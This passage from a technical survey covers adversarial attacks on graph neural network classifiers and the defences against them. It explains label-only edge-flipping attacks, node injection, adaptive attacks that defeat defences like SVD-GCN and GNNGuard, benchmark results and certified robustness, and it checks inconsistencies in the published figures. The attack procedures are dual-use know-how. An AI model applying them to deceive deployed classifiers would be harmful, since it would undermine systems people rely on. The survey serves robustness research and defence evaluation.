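The attacker measures the distance g by binary search between the original graph and one with a wrong label. A molecule of 30 atoms has 435 pairs of atoms, so a ray passes through at most 436 different graphs, and nine queries are enough to find where the label changes if it changes only once. The attacker can then compute the exact distance from the direction's entry for the pair whose flip changed the label. Mu and colleagues instead keep halving the interval until it is shorter than a set tolerance, so they may query the classifier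 with the same graph several times.

### Equal distances, different numbers of flips

An attacker on an image classifier tries to keep the ℓ2 distance from the original image small, whereas an attacker on a graph classifier tries to keep the number of flips small. Mu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two possible flips and two points on the decision boundary, (√6/4, √2/4) ≈ (0.61, 0.35) and (0.5, 0.5). Both points lie at a distance of √2/2 ≈ 0.71 from the original graph, so an attacker who minimises distance would consider them equally good. But the first point needs only one flip, because only one of its coordinates reaches the threshold, while the second needs two.

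(The first point couldn't really lie on the boundary, because the label changes only when some number reaches exactly 0.5. A third pair repairs the example. The coordinates 0.5, 0.35 and 0.35 also give a distance of 0.71, and they flip one edge.)

Mu and colleagues therefore minimise a different quantity:

p(Θ) = Σ clip( g(Θ) · θᵢ − 0.5 )

Here θᵢ is an entry of the direction after rescaling to length 1, and clip raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. The sum replaces the number of flips, which has no useful gradient because it changes only in whole steps. In the four rows of the table, p is 4, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.33.

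It is an imperfect stand-in. A direction that gives all five harmful flips the same entry switches them all on together, when each number is exactly 0.5, so p is 0. This is lower than the 0.33 in the last row of the table, even though the direction in that row needs only three flips. p is 0 for any direction whose flips all switch on together and change the label, however many there are.

Plain distance also ranks these two in the wrong order, giving 1.12 for the five equal entries and 1.21 for the last row, but the smallest successful set of flips still has the shortest distance overall. This is because k entries of at least 0.5 have a combined length of at least √k/2, which they reach when they all equal 0.5. In the toy example, the smallest successful set has three flips and a distance of 0.87. Mu and colleagues' experiments vary the starting point and the gradient estimate but not the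 objective, so it is unclear how much p adds to the attack.

### Finding a graph with the wrong label

A binary search needs a wrong label at the far end, so the attacker first has to find some changed graph that the classifier gets wrong. Mu and colleagues argue that flips scattered over the whole graph tend to interfere with one another, and they look for flips that lie close together:

1. Divide the graph into clusters of densely connected nodes.
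2. In each cluster, flip a random number of randomly chosen pairs and query the classifier. Do this five times for every node in the cluster, and keep the smallest set of flips that changes the label.
3. If no cluster yields a success, try the pairs that link two clusters, and after that all the pairs in the graph.

A graph of 30 nodes has 435 pairs of nodes, but if it splits into three equal clusters, each cluster has only 45. On NCI1, a collection of small molecules, this search changed the label of 88% of the graphs with an average of 12.6 flips. Drawing from all pairs at once changed the label of 59%, with an average of 43.1 flips.

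The best order depends on the graphs. On COIL, a set of graphs made from pictures of objects, about three quarters of the successful starting points came from within a cluster. The social networks in IMDB are much denser, and most of their starting points came from links between clusters. Mu and colleagues suggest that dense graphs are harder to divide into clusters.

When a classifier has many classes, the first wrong label that the attacker finds may not be the closest one. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attack that uses the model's confidence and looks for the fewest flips that change one node's label. The wrong class with the highest confidence often scores only slightly higher than the others, and targeting it can waste flips. The attack therefore tries a single flip towards each class, estimates which boundary is nearest, and starts in that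 direction. A label-only attacker can't compare confidences, but keeping the smallest successful set of flips is a rough substitute.

### One query for each direction

To improve the direction, the attacker adds a small random change to it and checks whether p rises or falls. Measuring p again would take a binary search each time. Sign-OPT, an attack on image classifiers, avoids this search by making a single query at the old distance. Mu and colleagues borrow this shortcut but hold p constant instead of the distance.

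In the move from the first row of the table to the second, the old value of p is 4. Along the new direction, p reaches 4 at a distance of 4.06, which the attacker can calculate without a query. The attacker then submits the graph at that point. All five flips are on and the label is B, so the boundary must be closer than before, and the sign is −1. Mu and colleagues combine the signs for 100 random changes into one estimate of the gradient, take a step, and repeat.

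The shortcut saved most of the queries and hardly affected the outcome. The target was a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GNN that adds up the representations of a node's neighbours.

| Collection | Queries, full search | Queries, shortcut | Average flips, full search | Average flips, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL | 9,859 | 1,622 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| IMDB | 12,943 | 1,800 | 16.1 | 16.2 |
| NCI1 | 10,305 | 1,822 | 7.6 | 7.2 |

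Mu and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected size of the gradient after T steps. Up to a constant, it is

√d · L / √T + √d · √(Q + d) / √Q

where d is the number of pairs, Q is the number of random changes per step, and L limits how abruptly the gradient of p can change. The first term vanishes as the attacker takes more steps, but the second stays the same, so the theorem doesn't promise that the search settles at a minimum. It also requires a finite L. In the toy example, p drops from 1.33 to 0.5 at the moment when the deletion overtakes the wasted flip, and no finite L allows such a jump. Mu and colleagues checked on five IMDB graphs that the gradient stays bounded, at around 0.1, which is a separate assumption of the theorem.

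### What carries over from images

Rays, binary search and one-query signs all work on graphs once a threshold produces whole edges. HopSkipJump's method of probing around a boundary point would work much less well. In the relaxed space, the boundary consists of flat pieces, each at right angles to one axis, because the label changes only when one number crosses 0.5 or several cross it together. At the boundary point in the last row of the table, the numbers are 0.78, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44 and 0.33. Probes that shift each number by less than 0.05 can switch only the deletion on or off. The estimated gradient then points along that pair's axis and contains no information about the other seven pairs.

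Small changes to a ray have a similar weakness, since they matter most when they change the order in which flips switch on. The order changes easily if many entries are nearly equal, as they would be if the attacker gave every flip from the initial search the same entry. The later steps may therefore work more by removing unnecessary flips from the starting set than by finding new ones.

One advantage of small graphs over photographs is that they have few dimensions. The formula that Ma and colleagues derived in 2025 for the accuracy of one-query signs gives an expected cosine of 0.03 for an ImageNet photograph with 200 queries. For an average NCI1 molecule, which has about 431 node pairs, it gives 0.38 with only 100 queries. The formula assumes a smooth boundary, so the real figure is probably lower. For the Cora citation network, which has 3.7 million node pairs, it gives 0.004, so an attack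 on the whole network would face at least as much difficulty as one on a large photograph.

### How large the budget was

Mu and colleagues attacked every test graph that the GIN had classified correctly: 304 in COIL, 77 in IMDB and 318 in NCI1. The default budget was 20%. Their text describes this as a share of the graph's edges, but the formula is

r = ‖A′ − A‖₀ / ( N(N − 1) )

where N is the number of nodes and ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that differ. Each flip changes two entries of the adjacency matrix, so r is the share of all node pairs that the attacker flips, whether or not an edge joins them. In a sparse graph there are far more pairs than edges. The table compares the two readings for a graph of average size.

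| Collection | Nodes | Edges | 20% of pairs | 20% of edges | Average flips used | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL | 21.5 | 54.2 | 44 | 11 | 4.3 | 92% |
| IMDB | 19.8 | 96.5 | 37 | 19 | 16.2 | 82% |
| NCI1 | 29.9 | 32.3 | 86 | 6 | 7.2 | 89% |

On NCI1, the formula allows 86 flips in a molecule with 32 bonds, enough to delete every bond and add 54 new ones. Most attacks used far fewer. But a limit of 20% of the edges would have allowed only about six flips, and the average successful attack used more than seven, so it would have ruled out many of the successes. It would have made less difference on COIL.

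Some of the published figures also conflict. Mu and colleagues write in their introduction that with a budget of 10% the attack succeeds on about 92% of the NCI1 graphs, compared with 75% for RL-S2V, and changes 4.33 edges on average. Their detailed results give NCI1 a success rate of 89% at the larger budget of 20%, with 7.16 flips. The 4.33 flips, and probably the 92%, are from COIL, where the success rate was 91.52%. The paper also reports that on NCI1 the attack added 12.84 edges and deleted 1.12, a total of about 14 flips, which is roughly twice the 7.16 reported elsewhere. On COIL the two totals agree.

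The attack by Mu and colleagues seems to outperform RL-S2V, though the size of the gap may not be reliable. They gave RL-S2V about the same number of queries and set its number of flips to the average for their own attack. With a budget of 15% on IMDB, their attack succeeded on 72% of the graphs and RL-S2V on fewer than 40%. The random baseline is less informative. Its success rate on COIL was only 9.25%, but it draws the share of pairs to flip uniformly between 0 and 100%, so about four fifths of its attempts exceed a 20% budget before they reach the classifier.

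A better test of boundary-following is to compare the complete attack with its own first stage.

| Collection | Success, initial search | Success, full attack | Flips, initial search | Flips, full attack | Queries, initial search | Queries, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL | 89% | 92% | 8.9 | 4.3 | 175 | 1,622 |
| IMDB | 79% | 82% | 17.3 | 16.2 | 293 | 1,800 |
| NCI1 | 88% | 89% | 12.6 | 7.2 | 437 | 1,822 |

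The initial search, which only tries random flips, produces nearly all the successes using at most a quarter of the queries. Following the boundary roughly halves the number of flips on COIL and NCI1 but barely reduces it on IMDB. The remaining queries allow about 14 steps at 100 queries each, so a longer search might find smaller changes. An attacker who only wants a wrong label within this generous budget could stop after the initial search.

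### Detecting the changed graphs, or filtering them

Mu and colleagues tested two defences. For the first, they trained a second GNN to tell changed graphs from normal ones. It worked best on the datasets where the attack had to change the graphs most. With a GIN as the detector and a budget of 20%, it missed 13% of the changed graphs on IMDB, 39% on NCI1 and 48% on COIL. The best detector on NCI1, a Graph U-Net, missed 25% but also raised a false alarm on 20% of the normal graphs. If a service received few attacks, most of the users it rejected would therefore be honest.

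These detectors had trained on examples of the same attack they had to detect. When Mu and colleagues trained them on graphs from a PGD attack instead, the detectors missed around 70% of the changed graphs on NCI1. However, the tests used only finished adversarial graphs. The attacker sends about 1,800 queries to produce each one, and the early queries can contain many more flips than the final graph, so a defender who watches the whole sequence would have more evidence.

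The second defence filters the graph before classification. It uses a singular value decomposition to write the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength, then discards the weakest. The strong patterns describe the graph's broad structure, and the idea is that an attacker's flips mostly affect the weak ones.

Keeping more than about 35% of the patterns preserved accuracy on unchanged graphs but left the attack's success rate high. Keeping fewer lowered both, with accuracy falling sharply on NCI1 and COIL. Even with 95% of the patterns removed, the classifier mislabeled about 40% of the adversarial graphs on NCI1. Mu and colleagues appear to have filtered graphs that the attacker had designed against the unfiltered model. A real attacker would query the filter and the classifier together, and could follow their combined decision boundary without knowing that the filter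 exists.

### Adding nodes instead of changing edges

Some attackers can't change the edges between existing nodes but can create new nodes, for example by opening accounts. They can use the same kind of optimisation if they fix the numbers for all pairs of original nodes at 0 and search only over pairs that include a new node. This search is much smaller, since one new node in a graph of 30 has 30 possible edges, compared with 435 pairs among the original nodes. Researchers have built a label-only injection attack in this way from an existing edge attack and tried it on COIL, IMDB and NCI1.

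Mu and colleagues considered node injection but decided against it. An injected node can only add edges, and its effect depends heavily on where it attaches. A node on the periphery of the graph needs more links to have the same effect, which makes it easier to notice. In the toy classifier, an attacker limited to injection can't delete a neighbour, and so needs three new nodes of feature −1 to change the label. If the attacker can also choose the features freely, a single new node with feature −3 lowers the sum from 2 to −1 and changes the label with one edge. The strength of an injection attack thus depends on the limits on the new nodes' features as well as on the number of edges.

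### Fewer than ten queries, or none

Later work has mostly moved away from following the boundary. *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) allows fewer than ten label queries for each target, too few for even one of Mu and colleagues' gradient estimates. The attack changes the label of a single node in a heterogeneous graph, which has several types of nodes and edges, such as papers, authors and the links between them. The attacker can see only the target's immediate surroundings.

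The attack has three stages:

1. Collect the visible neighbourhoods of all the targets and train a surrogate model on them, with separate weights for each type of edge.
2. Run PGD on the surrogate to get a probability for every permitted flip between the target and nodes of other types.
3. Draw whole sets of flips from these probabilities and submit them to the real classifier, until the label changes or the queries run out.

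The gradient comes entirely from the surrogate, and the attacker uses the labels only to check whether a finished attempt has worked. If the surrogate is poor, the draws could all fail, and the attacker would learn little from a handful of unchanged labels about how to correct the surrogate. Gao and colleagues report high success rates on three datasets (ACM, DBLP and a heterogeneous version of IMDB), including against defences that work on the graph's structure.

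Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Unsupervised Structural Attack and Defense for Graph Classification*, use no queries and no labels. They train a GNN to give similar representations to randomly altered copies of the same graph and different representations to different graphs. A second model then estimates how much each possible flip would change a graph's representation, measured by the cosine distance between old and new. The attacker makes the flips with the highest estimates and hopes that the real classifier is sensitive to the same changes.

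With three flips per graph, the largest drop in accuracy across six datasets was 6.67% for a GCN and 11.67% for a graph attention network. Wang and colleagues describe this as comparable to attacks that use labels. They also trained classifiers to keep a graph's representation stable under such flips, which recovered at most 3.89% and 5.00% of accuracy. Their results aren't directly comparable with those of Mu and colleagues, who allowed many more flips and counted only graphs that the classifier had classified correctly.

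Other researchers use label-only access to a GNN for different purposes. *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) presents an attack that tries to determine whether a graph was in the training set, using a second model that the attacker trains on similar data. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, use label queries to extract the model itself. Extraction can help with evasion, because an attacker with an accurate copy can compute gradients and run white-box attacks on it, without querying the original again until the adversarial graph is ready.

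## Defences and the attacks built to test them, 2019 to 2026

A defender can clean the graph before the network uses it, change how the network combines neighbours, or train the network on attacked graphs. Many defences rely on homophily, the tendency of edges to join similar nodes. In a citation graph, for example, papers mostly cite others on the same topic. Attacks tend to add edges between dissimilar papers, so such an edge looks suspicious.

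### Cleaning the graph

*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, the 2019 paper that brought integrated gradients to graph attacks, also proposed one of the simplest defences. Jaccard-GCN computes a similarity for the two nodes on every edge:

J(u,v) = features that both nodes have / features that at least one of them has

The GCN-Jaccard defence computes the Jaccard similarity J between the features of the two nodes joined by each edge. It deletes the edge if J is below a threshold and trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. In a citation graph, J is the number of words two papers share divided by the number of distinct words across both. For two papers with 20 words each, five of them shared, J is 5/35 ≈ 0.14.

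A similar filter for the toy classifier could drop every edge between nodes whose features differ by more than 1.5. The target then loses its one neighbour with feature −1, and its mean rises from 0.5 to 1. Adding three −1 nodes no longer changes the label, because the filter deletes their edges. But if the graph also contains nodes with feature −0.4, the filter keeps their edges to the target, since the features differ by only 1.4. An attacker who connects three of these nodes and deletes the two neighbours with feature 1 brings the mean to (1 − 1.2)/4 = −0.05, which changes the label to B. This attack takes five flips instead of three, and testing the filter only with the old attack would not reveal it.

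SVD-GCN (2020) replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation. The idea came from the observation that the Nettack attack mostly affects components with small singular values, which the approximation discards. Mu and colleagues later tried this kind of filter against their label-only attack.

Pro-GNN learns a new graph together with the classifier. It alternates between training the network and adjusting the weights of the edges, so as to reduce

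classification loss + distance from the original graph + sparsity penalty + rank penalty + feature penalty

Pro-GNN's three penalties favour a graph with few edges, a low-rank adjacency matrix, and similar features at the two ends of each edge. The rank penalty is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and computing them makes Pro-GNN very slow to train.

### Changing how neighbours count

In each layer of the network, GNNGuard (2020) computes the cosine similarity between the current representations of the two nodes on each edge, gives dissimilar neighbours less weight, and removes the edges with the lowest weights. It carries over part of the previous layer's weights so that the graph doesn't change too abruptly between layers.

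RobustGCN (2019) represents each node by a normal distribution instead of a single list of numbers, and gives less weight to neighbours with a high variance. GRAND randomly sets features to zero, averages them across neighbours up to several steps away, and trains the network to make the same prediction for several random versions of the features. This discourages the network from relying on any one neighbour.

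Robust aggregation replaces the average with a statistic that is less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median. A single extreme value can shift a mean by any amount, so connecting one node with feature −3 to the toy target changes its label. The median of the same five values (1, 1, 1, −1 and −3) is still 1, and an attacker needs three such nodes to make it negative. Soft-Median, by Geisler and colleagues, uses a smooth approximation of the median so that the network can still learn from gradients.

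A median limits the influence of each false neighbour but doesn't remove it, and the influence of many false neighbours adds up. RUNG, a more recent defence, aims to remove this bias. One can think of every neighbour as pulling the node's value towards its own. In a mean, the pull grows with the difference d between the two values, and in a median it is the same for every d. The penalty that RUNG uses, called the minimax concave penalty, makes the pull proportional to

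1 − d/γ if d is less than γ, and 0 otherwise

With γ = 3, a neighbour that differs from the target by 1 has a pull of 0.67, and one that differs by 4 has none. As with the filter in the toy example, an attacker can still use neighbours that differ moderately from the target.

### Attacks adapted to each defence

Image researchers learned early that weak tests make defences look strong. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images, and Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues argue that graph researchers had ignored this lesson. Hardly any had used an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. They usually attacked an undefended GCN, often with Nettack or Metattack, and then tested the defended model on the changed graph.

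Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories. Before running any experiments, they picked seven, usually the most cited in each category. The seven were Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, RobustGCN and Soft-Median. They left out adversarial training.

The researchers adapted the attacks to the defences. If a defence filters edges, the attacker can search only among edges that pass the filter. If it adds a term to the training loss, the attacker can add the same term to the attack's loss. Some defences also contain a step without a useful gradient. A hard threshold, for instance, gives a gradient of zero to every edge it deletes, so an attacker using gradients can't tell which of those edges might help. The researchers replaced or switched off such steps while searching for edges to add or delete, then tested those changes on the complete defence.

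SVD-GCN took about three days of work for a first successful attack, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN. The gradients of its low-rank approximation are unstable. With D for the attacker's changes to the adjacency matrix A, the researchers therefore replaced the approximation with

LowRank(A + D) ≈ LowRank(A) + D ∘ W

Here ∘ multiplies matching entries, and W measures how well each possible edge fits the strong patterns already in A. The attack is then weighted towards flips that the filter will let through, which are often new edges to nodes with many neighbours. With a budget of 2% of the edges, it lowered SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML below 24%.

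Attacking Pro-GNN took more trial and error. At first, the attacks worked only if the defender trained the model from the same random starting weights as the attacker. The researchers fixed this by training several models from different starting weights and choosing one at random for each PGD step. They also dropped the slow rank penalty from these models and started the search from a perturbed graph that had already worked against a GCN.

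Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median. A similarity filter that rejects false edges can't restore real ones that the attacker has removed.

To compare defences without choosing a single attack budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted each defence's accuracy against the budget, using the strongest attack they had found at each point. For attacks on the whole test set, they scored each defence by the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. They measured the area only up to the budget where the curve drops to that level, because a defender could then do just as well by discarding the graph. A network that ignores edges scores 0%, and one that is always right scores 100%. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve.

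The defences' robustness scores were 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from a GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than a plain GCN under global attack, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median kept some of their advantage in some settings, though less than their developers had reported. The researchers had tuned each defence to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on the clean graph, so poor tuning doesn't explain the result.

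Models with higher accuracy on the clean graph also tended to be more robust, with no sign of the trade-off researchers had seen with images. The defences ranked differently on Cora-ML and Citeseer, the only two datasets in the main experiments. GRAND, for example, did better on Citeseer.

The researchers published their attacked graphs as a minimum test for new defences. In 15 of 16 cases, however, the attack designed for a model did more damage than any transferred from another model. They note that SVD-GCN would partly pass the test if the collection didn't include the graphs made to attack it.

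Developers can miss weaknesses in a new defence even when they try to break it. The original papers on SVD-GCN and Soft-Median both included adaptive attacks, but Mujkanovic and colleagues found stronger ones. *GPromptShield* (2026) attributes such weaknesses to reliance on fixed properties of adversarial edges, such as dissimilar features, because an attacker can choose edges that don't have them. It describes training a detector on edges generated by attacks instead, which removes the need to specify the properties in advance. The detector may still miss edges from attacks it hasn't seen, as happened with the detectors that Mu and colleagues trained on PGD graphs.

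### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training keeps the graph as it is and changes what the network learns. The aim is to find the weights θ that minimise

max over permitted graphs G′ of Σ loss(v, G′, θ)

where the sum runs over the training nodes. Computing the exact maximum is too hard, so in practice one attacks the current model in every training round and updates the weights on the resulting graph.

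Gosch and colleagues found that much of the earlier evidence for adversarial training came from the transductive setting, where a model can seem robust simply by storing the clean graph. They proved that the model with the lowest error on the clean graph becomes an optimal solution to the adversarial training problem if it also stores that graph. A model's worst-case error can never be lower than its clean error, because the attacker may change nothing, and the two errors are equal for a model that stores the graph.

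In practice, the clean graph gets into training through self-training. A first model predicts labels for all the unlabelled nodes, which in the transductive setting include the test nodes, and a second model trains on those predictions as if they were true. Gosch and colleagues tested self-training and adversarial training separately for a GCN on Cora. Self-training alone produced most of the robustness that *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* had credited to adversarial training. Adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust, and combining the two was only slightly better than self-training alone.

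They also suspected that a GCN isn't flexible enough to benefit fully from adversarial training, because it mixes a node with its neighbours in a fixed way. They turned to GPRGNN, which first computes class scores H from each node's own features and then mixes them:

scores = γ₀ · H + γ₁ · Â · H + γ₂ · Â² · H + …

Multiplying by Â once averages over direct neighbours, and multiplying twice reaches nodes two steps away. The network learns the coefficients γ, so it can reduce the influence of neighbours that attackers tend to exploit. With γ₀ = 1 and the others at 0, it ignores the edges. This flexibility is also why GPRGNN was the network that memorised the labels in the transductive tests.

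For a fairer test, Gosch and colleagues kept the test nodes out of training. The table gives accuracy on Citeseer, calculated from the differences they report. Both attacks can change up to 25% of the edges, but LR-BCD can change at most half of any one node's edges. The adversarially trained models also used self-training, which no longer reveals the test nodes.

| Model | Attack used in training | No attack | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
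|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | None | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN | LR-BCD | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| Soft-Median | None | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| GPRGNN | None | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 72.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% |

The adversarially trained GPRGNN lost less than four points of accuracy under the LR-BCD attack and was more accurate than the GCN even without an attack. Most of the gain depended on combining GPRGNN with adversarial training, since neither GPRGNN without adversarial training nor the adversarially trained GCN performed nearly as well. Each of the two adversarially trained versions of GPRGNN did better than the other under the attack it was trained on.

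The results varied on other graphs. On Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages where linked pages often belong to different classes, the PR-BCD attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 41.9% to 6.9%. Adversarially trained GPRGNN started lower, at 38.4%, but fell only to 28.9%.

Adversarial training can teach a graph neural network to ignore edges if the attacker has too much freedom to change them. Gosch and colleagues saw this on Karate Club, a small social network, when they removed the limit on edge changes per node. The resulting model resisted changes to the edges but made little use of them, while a model trained with the limit still used the graph.

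The attacks in these tests, PR-BCD and LR-BCD, had full access to each model, but they are closely related and were also used in training. EvA, which searches without gradients, later did more damage than PR-BCD to ordinary models in the same inductive setting, so a search of this kind might reduce these accuracies further.

### What the 2026 benchmark measured

The benchmark that Ngo and colleagues published in May 2026 is much larger than these studies, with 453,461 experiments that each involved training one model. About 78% (354,501) were for choosing settings such as the learning rate and the number of layers, and the other 98,960 tested attacks. The seven attacks are Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA, GOttack and a simple baseline that the researchers designed. The six datasets are Cora, Citeseer, PubMed, Ogbn-Arxiv, Squirrel and Chameleon, although the defences were not run on Ogbn-Arxiv.

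Ngo and colleagues' abstract mentions eight defences, but their main text and results cover nine: Jaccard-GCN, GARNET, GRAND, GCORN, NoisyGNN, GNNGuard, RobustGCN, ElasticGNN and RUNG. As in the earlier study of adaptive attacks, adversarial training is missing. Ngo and colleagues excluded it because it requires the clean graph, which a defender usually doesn't have after a poisoning attack.

Ngo and colleagues were mainly concerned that small choices in the set-up could decide the results. Many researchers follow the Nettack paper and pick targets by margin or at random, which leaves out most nodes with many neighbours. Ngo and colleagues instead chose 50 targets for each run: ten each with the highest degree, the lowest degree, the highest margin and the lowest margin, and ten at random. Choosing targets partly by degree lowered the attacks' success rates on undefended models by 9.8 percentage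 points on average, and by 15 on PubMed.

High-degree nodes were hard to attack even without a defence. In the poisoning tests on the three citation networks, average misclassification rates for these nodes ranged from 5% to 28%. On Cora, the average rate across three strong evasion attacks fell from 88% for papers with one neighbour to 61% for papers with five and 31% for papers with ten.

High-degree nodes are harder to attack partly because the attacker has the same number of edge flips for every target, and each flip changes the mean over a larger neighbourhood by less. Adding a neighbour with value −1 lowers a mean of 0.5 by 0.3 if the mean is over four values, but by only 0.04 if it is over 40. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead set the budget in proportion to the target's degree, and found that the number of flips needed usually grew in the same proportion. High-degree nodes are therefore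 safer from an attacker who can make only a few changes, but less so from one who can change a given share of a node's edges.

Attack success also depends on the model's settings. Attack studies often use a GNN with fixed settings, whereas someone deploying a model would normally choose the settings that do best on validation data. Tuning models this way changed attack success rates by between −16 and +19 percentage points, with an average change of about five points in either direction. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but sometimes harder on PubMed.

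### A nearly random attack

The baseline, L1D-RND, uses no gradients, labels or surrogate model. For each change, it tosses a coin to decide whether to add or delete an edge:

1. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes that aren't neighbours of the target and connects the one with the highest degree.
2. To delete one, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours and disconnects the one with the largest influence score, which is the sum of the absolute feature values of that neighbour and the nodes around it.

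With one flip per target, attacking 50 papers in Cora took 0.17 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD.

L1D-RND had the worst average rank of the seven attacks against undefended models on the citation networks, but it came first in 19 of 45 evasion settings against defended models. Those settings cover three of the nine defences, each tested on three datasets at five budgets. Thirteen of the 19 first places came from the 15 settings with GRAND. It had the worst average rank against Jaccard-GCN, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN.

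The table shows the share of initially correct target papers in Cora that each attack got misclassified, in the evasion tests.

| Model | Nettack, 1 flip | L1D-RND, 1 flip | Nettack, 5 flips | L1D-RND, 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (undefended) | 29.6% | 13.2% | 63.7% | 32.1% |
| RobustGCN | 28.4% | 15.6% | 61.3% | 35.1% |
| RUNG | 19.2% | 22.8% | 42.7% | 30.4% |
| GRAND | 12.7% | 34.1% | 51.7% | 72.0% |
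| GNNGuard | 6.8% | 6.3% | 25.1% | 18.7% |

GRAND more than halves Nettack's success with one edge flip, but L1D-RND does over twice as much damage to GRAND as to an undefended GCN. The defence seems to have replaced one weakness with another. Ngo and colleagues suspect that links to high-degree nodes cause the damage because these nodes bring in information from many others. They also suspect that defences are designed for more carefully optimised attacks. In their tests, adding edges to high-degree nodes was often enough without deleting any. L1D-RND is not entirely random, and it did better than purely random flips in 84% of settings, with an average lead of 13.4 points against GRAND.

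GNNGuard was the most robust defence on the citation networks. With one flip, the seven attacks changed an average of 5.0% of its correct predictions in the evasion tests and 5.9% in the poisoning tests. The main text ranks GRAND second, but an appendix ranks RUNG second, with lower average rates than GRAND. However, the researchers could not complete RUNG's tests on PubMed within their time limit.

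### A perfect score without a graph

On Chameleon, another Wikipedia network in which linked pages often differ, no attack changed any of GNNGuard's correct predictions at any budget, because GNNGuard had deleted every edge. Its predictions depended only on each page's own features, so edge flips could not affect them.

The benchmark's misclassification rate counts only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it doesn't penalise a defence for discarding useful information. A network that ignores edges would score 0%, the best possible result, on every dataset. It would also score 0 on the area measure that Mujkanovic and colleagues used for global attacks, but on that measure 0 means that the defence is no better than having no graph.

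On Squirrel, GNNGuard misclassified 35.7% of the targets under four of the attacks, whether they made one flip or five. The flips therefore probably didn't cause these errors.

RUNG had average misclassification rates below 2% on both Wikipedia networks in the evasion tests with one flip, and Ngo and colleagues call it the best defence there. It too can remove edges between very different nodes, so one would need to know how much of the graph it still uses. (An appendix lists RUNG and GRAND among the defences that fail on these networks, but it appears to treat the attacks' success rates as scores for the defences, so that lower rates look like a decline.)

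### Should the attacker know the defence?

GNNGuard's strong results on the citation networks seem to contradict the earlier study by Mujkanovic and colleagues, where it wasn't among the defences that kept an advantage under adaptive attack. The main difference between the studies is what the attacker knew. The target selection that Ngo and colleagues criticise doesn't explain the conflict, because Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested single-node attacks on targets with 1 to 25 neighbours.

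Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed around each defence's mechanism because they believe that, in practice, neither side has access to the other's model or strategy. In most of their tests, the attacker trained a surrogate model without a defence and transferred the resulting attack to the defended model. They also ran PR-BCD directly on defended models and report that this made only a marginal difference.

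That comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that a gradient attack applied directly to a defence can fail because the defence disrupts the gradients, and GNNGuard's removal of edges could do this. Their own attacks worked only after they had dealt with such disruptions one by one.

They argue for adaptive attacks because any attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness. A better attack may exist, and a stronger attack gives a tighter limit. They therefore think that anyone who proposes a defence should have to seriously try to break it. They accept that transferred attacks also matter for security, since a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data.

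The benchmark is a reasonable guide to how a defence performs against existing attacks that haven't been adapted to it. GNNGuard protects against such attacks on citation networks. On Cora, for example, it reduced PR-BCD's success rate with one flip from 32% to 8%. But GNNGuard's method is public, so even an attacker without access to the model could guess that it filters out dissimilar neighbours, and could choose similar-looking neighbours or delete real edges instead.

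GRAND's results also count against relying on transferred attacks. L1D-RND uses no information about GRAND, yet with one flip on Cora it succeeded almost three times as often as Nettack. Even if the defence stays secret, an attacker who tries a different method can find a weakness that a set of transferred attacks missed.

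## What can be proved, and whether a changed graph keeps its label

A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated budget alters a prediction. It therefore gives a lower bound on the prediction's robustness, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound. For the toy classifier, trying all 36 sets of one or two flips is enough to certify a budget of two. A paper in Cora has far too many sets of flips to try one by one, so certifying its prediction requires a proof that covers them all at once.

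The first certificates for GNNs date from 2019. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) describes one by Zügner and Günnemann for changes to node features and one by Bojchevski and Günnemann for changes to edges. Zügner and Günnemann added another for edges in 2020. All three work only for node classification and for a few kinds of network, such as the GCN. They also rely on a limit on the changes at each node, and their guarantees are weaker if only the total number of changes across the graph is limited.

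### Majority votes over noisy graphs

Randomised smoothing works with any GNN, including those that label whole graphs, because it uses only the network's outputs. Researchers had developed it mainly for continuous data such as images, and Bojchevski and colleagues adapted it to graphs. The defender builds a smoothed classifier from an existing GNN as follows:

1. Make many noisy copies of the graph, deleting each edge with probability p₋ and adding each absent edge with probability p₊.
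2. Classify every copy with the GNN. The smoothed prediction is the class with the most votes.
3. Use the votes to compute a lower bound on p, the probability that a random copy gets this class.
4. Calculate how far p could fall if an attacker made a given number of additions and deletions before the noise. If it must stay above one half, no such attack changes the smoothed prediction.

The last step takes the worst case over all classifiers that have the same p on the original graph. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the GNN inside it.

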